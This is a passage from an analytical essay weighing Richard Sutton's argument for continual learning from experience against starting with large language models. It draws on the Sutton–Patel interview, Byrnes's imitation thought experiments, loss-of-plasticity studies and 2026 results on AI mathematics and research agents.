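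By this measure, an agent that stops learning is suboptimal whatever its capacity. That gives Sutton's emphasis on continual learning only limited support. Such an agent scores zero because the measure compares it with itself, and the result doesn't show that useful jobs, such as delivering parcels or writing software, reward interactivity. The experimental finding is more telling. Deep nonlinear networks, the kind behind nearly all modern AI, struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks, which are far less expressive, sustained more of it as they grew. If this holds outside the paper's test task, making an ordinary network bigger won't by itself keep it learning.

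### Videos on imitation, large-scale training and GPT-4

The videos come closer to the dispute about LLMs. Meyer's *This AI Learns from YouTube* moves from imitation to RL, as does OpenAI's *Video PreTraining* (2022). OpenAI paid people to play Minecraft and recorded about 2,000 hours of their key presses and mouse movements. It used these recordings to train a network to infer players' actions from video, then used the network to label about 70,000 hours of footage from the internet. An agent learned to imitate the players in that footage, and RL improved it further.

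The result is awkward for Sutton, given his remark to Patel about starting with human knowledge. RL from a random start earned almost no reward, because random key presses almost never produce a useful tool. After imitation, RL produced an agent that could sometimes make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player about 20 minutes. But OpenAI had to penalise the agent for straying too far from what it had imitated, or it would have lost skills before it found a use for them. So the work is also an example of the forgetting that Sutton wants to prevent. It isn't clear from the title of Meyer's chapter of criticisms whether he finds the benefit of imitation or the forgetting more important.

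In *RL Foundation Models Are Coming!*, Meyer covers meta-learning, memory and automatic curricula, the main ingredients of DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). DeepMind used RL to train an agent on a huge range of simulated 3D tasks, favouring those that were neither too easy nor too hard for it. Given a new task, the agent improved within a few attempts, about as quickly as people did. It had no human text or video to imitate, which Sutton should like. However, the network's weights stayed fixed during those attempts, and the agent adapted only through its memory of recent events, much as an LLM adapts to what is in its prompt. The exclamation mark in Meyer's title suggests enthusiasm for large-scale RL, but that isn't an endorsement of scaling LLMs.

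Meyer states his approval in only one title, the chapter "Why I like this paper" in his video *Agent Learns to Do Reinforcement Learning*. Results on bandits, robustness and speed follow it. Learning how to do RL is a form of meta-learning, which Sutton also wants. But Meyer is approving of the paper rather than of Sutton's views, and many researchers who disagree with Sutton about LLMs also work on meta-learning.

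Meyer's most direct treatment of an LLM is *Sparks of AGI*, a 22-minute video that goes through a 2023 Microsoft paper with more than a hundred pages of experiments on GPT-4, including its use of tools and its mistakes in mathematics. He covers the limitations just before a final chapter on AGI. Microsoft's researchers argued that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI. They also reported that it answered 88 to 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, which is 92, and that it did much better when it wrote out the intermediate steps.

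Errors of that kind are outdated and aren't evidence about the models of 2026. Another limitation on Microsoft's list has stayed relevant for longer: the model couldn't learn from anything that happened after its training ended. Sutton and Javed were still making that complaint to Sequoia Capital three years later. Meyer shares their concern in his research, but he could believe that an agent must keep learning and still think an LLM is a good place to start.

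## Does the case for experience over language models hold up?

In their September 2025 interview, Sutton and Patel disagreed mainly about whether an LLM is a good place to start. Sutton claimed that LLMs imitate people, have no goal in the world that defines what is right, don't learn from what happens after deployment, and depend on a limited supply of human data. These claims describe pretraining well but fit the LLMs of 2026 less well, because developers now also train them with RL on tasks whose results a program can check.

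### Imitation

Sutton's distinction between predicting words and predicting the world didn't persuade Patel, who thought that imitating trillions of words of internet text requires a model of the world. He also pointed out that an LLM will predict a user's response if asked. Sutton answered that the LLM won't change if the user then responds differently. That is a fair test of whether a system learns, but a system that doesn't learn from new events can still have accurate knowledge of the world.

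They also disagreed about how people learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on cultural evolution. An Arctic hunter can't work out alone how to make bait, find a seal and prepare the meat safely, so each generation copies its elders and makes small adjustments. Sutton agreed, but called this "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". He pointed out that babies wave their hands about with no examples to copy, and that squirrels don't go to school. He thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He may be right about animals, but engineers don't have to reproduce a squirrel's abilities before a human's. As Patel noted, AI can solve hard mathematical problems, which almost no animal can, yet it lacks the continual learning that all mammals have.

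Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, later argued that imitation and RL are continuous with each other and complementary. Simplified versions of the two training rules show what "continuous" could mean:

imitation: change in weights = α × (direction that makes the person's word more likely)

RL: change in weights = α × reward × (direction that makes the model's own answer more likely)

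Here α is the step size. If the reward is always 1 and the person's word replaces the model's answer, the RL rule becomes the imitation rule. But then the model no longer acts and learns from the consequences, which is what Sutton cares about, so the similarity between the formulas is little help in judging his argument.

The claim that imitation and RL are complementary is stronger, because RL can only reinforce a success after one has happened. If a problem needs 20 correct steps in a row, with 100 options at each, a system that picks at random succeeds about once in 10⁴⁰ attempts, so in practice it learns nothing. If imitation has taught it to pick correctly 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 87 attempts (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.0115), which gives RL about a dozen successes to reinforce in every thousand attempts. OpenAI's Minecraft agent needed imitation for the same reason.

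### Goals

Sutton doesn't count predicting the next word as a goal, because the prediction doesn't affect which word comes next. He told Patel that without a goal, there is no right thing to say. He concludes that nothing in an LLM can count as prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is an initial belief about what is true.

RL on checkable tasks weakens this argument. The developer sets a problem, the LLM writes many answers, and a program checks each one, for example by running tests on code or comparing a number with the known solution. Training then makes the successful answers more likely. The right thing to say, in Sutton's sense, is now whatever gets the reward. What the LLM learned from text can also be right or wrong, depending on whether it helps get that reward.

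When Patel raised the Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton accepted that a system working on its problems has the goal of finding a proof, but he treated mathematics as a special case. He said that working out what follows from assumptions is like standard planning, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world. This difference matters in practice because a program can often check an LLM's code in minutes and the LLM can try again thousands of times, while a shop that changes its prices may wait months to find out whether that was a good idea, and it can't go back and try different prices over the same period.

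### Learning on the job

Sutton told Patel that the Big World Problem is also why people have to learn on the job. An LLM's training may cover what customers usually like but not what a particular customer likes. Developers can put such facts in the prompt or have the LLM keep notes, without changing its weights. Sutton wants the agent to learn them by updating its weights.

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) argued that notes aren't enough. He imagines a transformer, the kind of network behind LLMs, watching a deep Q network learn the Atari game Breakout by RL. Over a million iterations, the deep Q network goes from random to skilled play, and the transformer learns to predict its moves. He then imagines freezing the transformer's weights and letting it play. Byrnes doesn't expect it to keep improving over the next ten million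 moves, the way a real learner could.

With unlimited computation, an ideal imitator could search every possible program and would eventually find the deep Q network's learning algorithm. Training a transformer searches only what a transformer with fixed weights can compute. The transformer would have to reproduce millions of changes to another network's weights using only its own activations, the temporary signals that pass through it. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it. The learning then comes from running the algorithm rather than from imitation.

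One commenter on the post objected that an LLM can write down what it has worked out and read it back, so it isn't limited to one pass through its layers. Byrnes replied with another thought experiment. He imagined training an LLM on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that it would fail on tricky questions that the books don't answer directly, however many notes it wrote. For every word it produces, it has to make sense of the books and notes from scratch in a single pass, and it can't understand eigenvectors before it understands matrices. A student's brain, by contrast, changes as she reads the same books over weeks. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run this experiment. The commenter agreed that current models would fail, but thought RL could teach a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers.

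I find it hard to fault the argument as far as imitation alone goes.

Byrnes's argument is weaker against LLMs that have also gone through RL, and he conceded to another commenter that he had been "a bit sloppy" in moving between several claims. It also doesn't rule out an LLM with a separate algorithm that updates its weights. Byrnes expects somebody to invent real continual learning eventually, and he warns readers not to infer that LLMs can't scale to superintelligence. His argument therefore supports Sutton on learning in the weights, but leaves open whether a pretrained LLM could do that learning.

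### Networks that stop learning

Continuing to train a network wouldn't be enough, because besides forgetting old skills, it can lose the ability to learn new ones, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, demonstrated this in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) and extended the experiments in *Nature* in 2024.

One test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network learned to tell two randomly chosen classes apart, then a new pair, and so on for 2,000 tasks. The researchers scored it only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs couldn't lower its score. Because the pairs were random, later tasks were no harder on average. With standard training, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear network.

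In another test, Dohare and colleagues gave an 18-layer network five new classes of images at a time until it had 100. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. They found a similar decline in a simulated ant that learned to walk by RL while the ground's friction kept changing. So learning from experience doesn't avoid the problem if the network is a standard one.

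Penalising large weights substantially reduced the loss of plasticity, and continual backprop, the method from Step 2 of the Alberta Plan, appeared to prevent it indefinitely. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) later compared remedies on these tests and others, with more mixed results. Standard training lost plasticity on every test. Continual backprop failed on the test that adds classes, and the penalty on large weights failed on the ImageNet pairs. That penalty worked on every test when combined with a second one that keeps the network's internal features varied.

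These experiments suggest that an LLM may have trouble learning on the job for years. However, they used small networks and long sequences of tasks, whereas an LLM usually goes through only a few stages of training. The remedies also count against Sutton's wider case. If an extra penalty during ordinary training also works on large networks, developers could add it to LLMs without a new architecture.

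### Human data and the Bitter Lesson

People who want to scale LLMs read the Bitter Lesson as support because pretraining is a general method that improves with more computation and doesn't require anyone to write down the rules of grammar. Sutton acknowledged to Patel that LLMs exploit massive computation "up to the limits of the Internet", but said they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. Adding more of this knowledge makes them better and feels good, as building in knowledge by hand did in the cases his essay describes. He expects systems that get their data from experience to overtake LLMs.

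His best precedent is Go, where AlphaZero was stronger than its predecessor, AlphaGo, which had learned from human games before it played against itself. Sutton told Patel that doing without human knowledge made the difference. But in most jobs, unlike in Go, a program can't generate its own practice, and human text may be the most efficient way to avoid years of random mistakes. Patel compares pretrained LLMs to fossil fuels, which were a necessary intermediate stage.

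Sutton accepts some kinds of head start. He told Patel that copying what one AI has learned into the next would be a huge saving, and much more important than learning from people. Patel said that supporters of LLMs would agree that most future computation will go into learning from experience. That leaves a narrower dispute about whether to begin with human text. Sutton worries that people who do so get locked in, though he said he was speculating about the reason. LLM developers have added RL to pretraining, so they don't seem to be completely locked in.

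The supply of human data hasn't yet stopped pretraining from improving. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that an age of scaling was ending and another age of research would begin in 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). But OpenAI's models have since improved much faster at predicting text than they did before. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the models' log-perplexity, which measures how badly they predict text held back from training. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so the trend may differ for other kinds of text. The improvement may also have come more from computation or better methods than from data, which would fit Sutskever's prediction.

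### The evidence from 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) highlighted one of them, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a certificate from the proof checker Lean. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find approximations even slightly better than those a standard method gives. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

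These proofs show that a system which starts by imitating people can do more than repeat what people know. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". In March, Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that LLMs weren't coming up with useful new conceptual frames, but that part of his evidence is now out of date.

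The proof also bears on Sutton's claim to Patel that solving a problem with only one solution doesn't require generalisation. Moshkovitz thinks a more natural proof may exist, in which case the AI found one of several possible proofs. She also called the paper "horribly written", so Sutton could still say that the AI hadn't found a good proof.

Proving conjectures doesn't test Sutton's claims about learning on the job and in the physical world, because a conjecture comes with a complete statement of the problem and the rules of proof don't change while the system works. Even in mathematics, though, results need checking. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. This fits Sutton's insistence that a learner needs some way to tell what is right.

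AI research is a harder test because it involves experiments and a company's own code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

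Sutton could attribute the 25% to the peculiarities of OpenAI's systems, which an agent would have to learn on the job. But the work may just be harder, and the figures don't distinguish between the two explanations. The improvement since March is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Stronger models probably account for some of it. A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that a whole line of models learns from consequences in this way, one release at a time. That may be enough for skills many users need, but it won't teach an agent how a particular office works.

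Research judgment is still a weakness of AI agents. According to The Rundown AI, the OpenAI researchers interviewed for the report criticised their agents' judgment and said people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. But they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) presents tentative evidence that open-ended research remains difficult for the best agents.

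People develop research judgment over years of working on their own projects. This is the kind of learning Sutton has in mind, but better training might also give LLMs much of that judgment. A direct test would be to give two copies of the same LLM the same job for a year, letting one update its weights and the other only keep notes. If the first became much more useful, Sutton would be right about continual learning and Patel about starting with an LLM.
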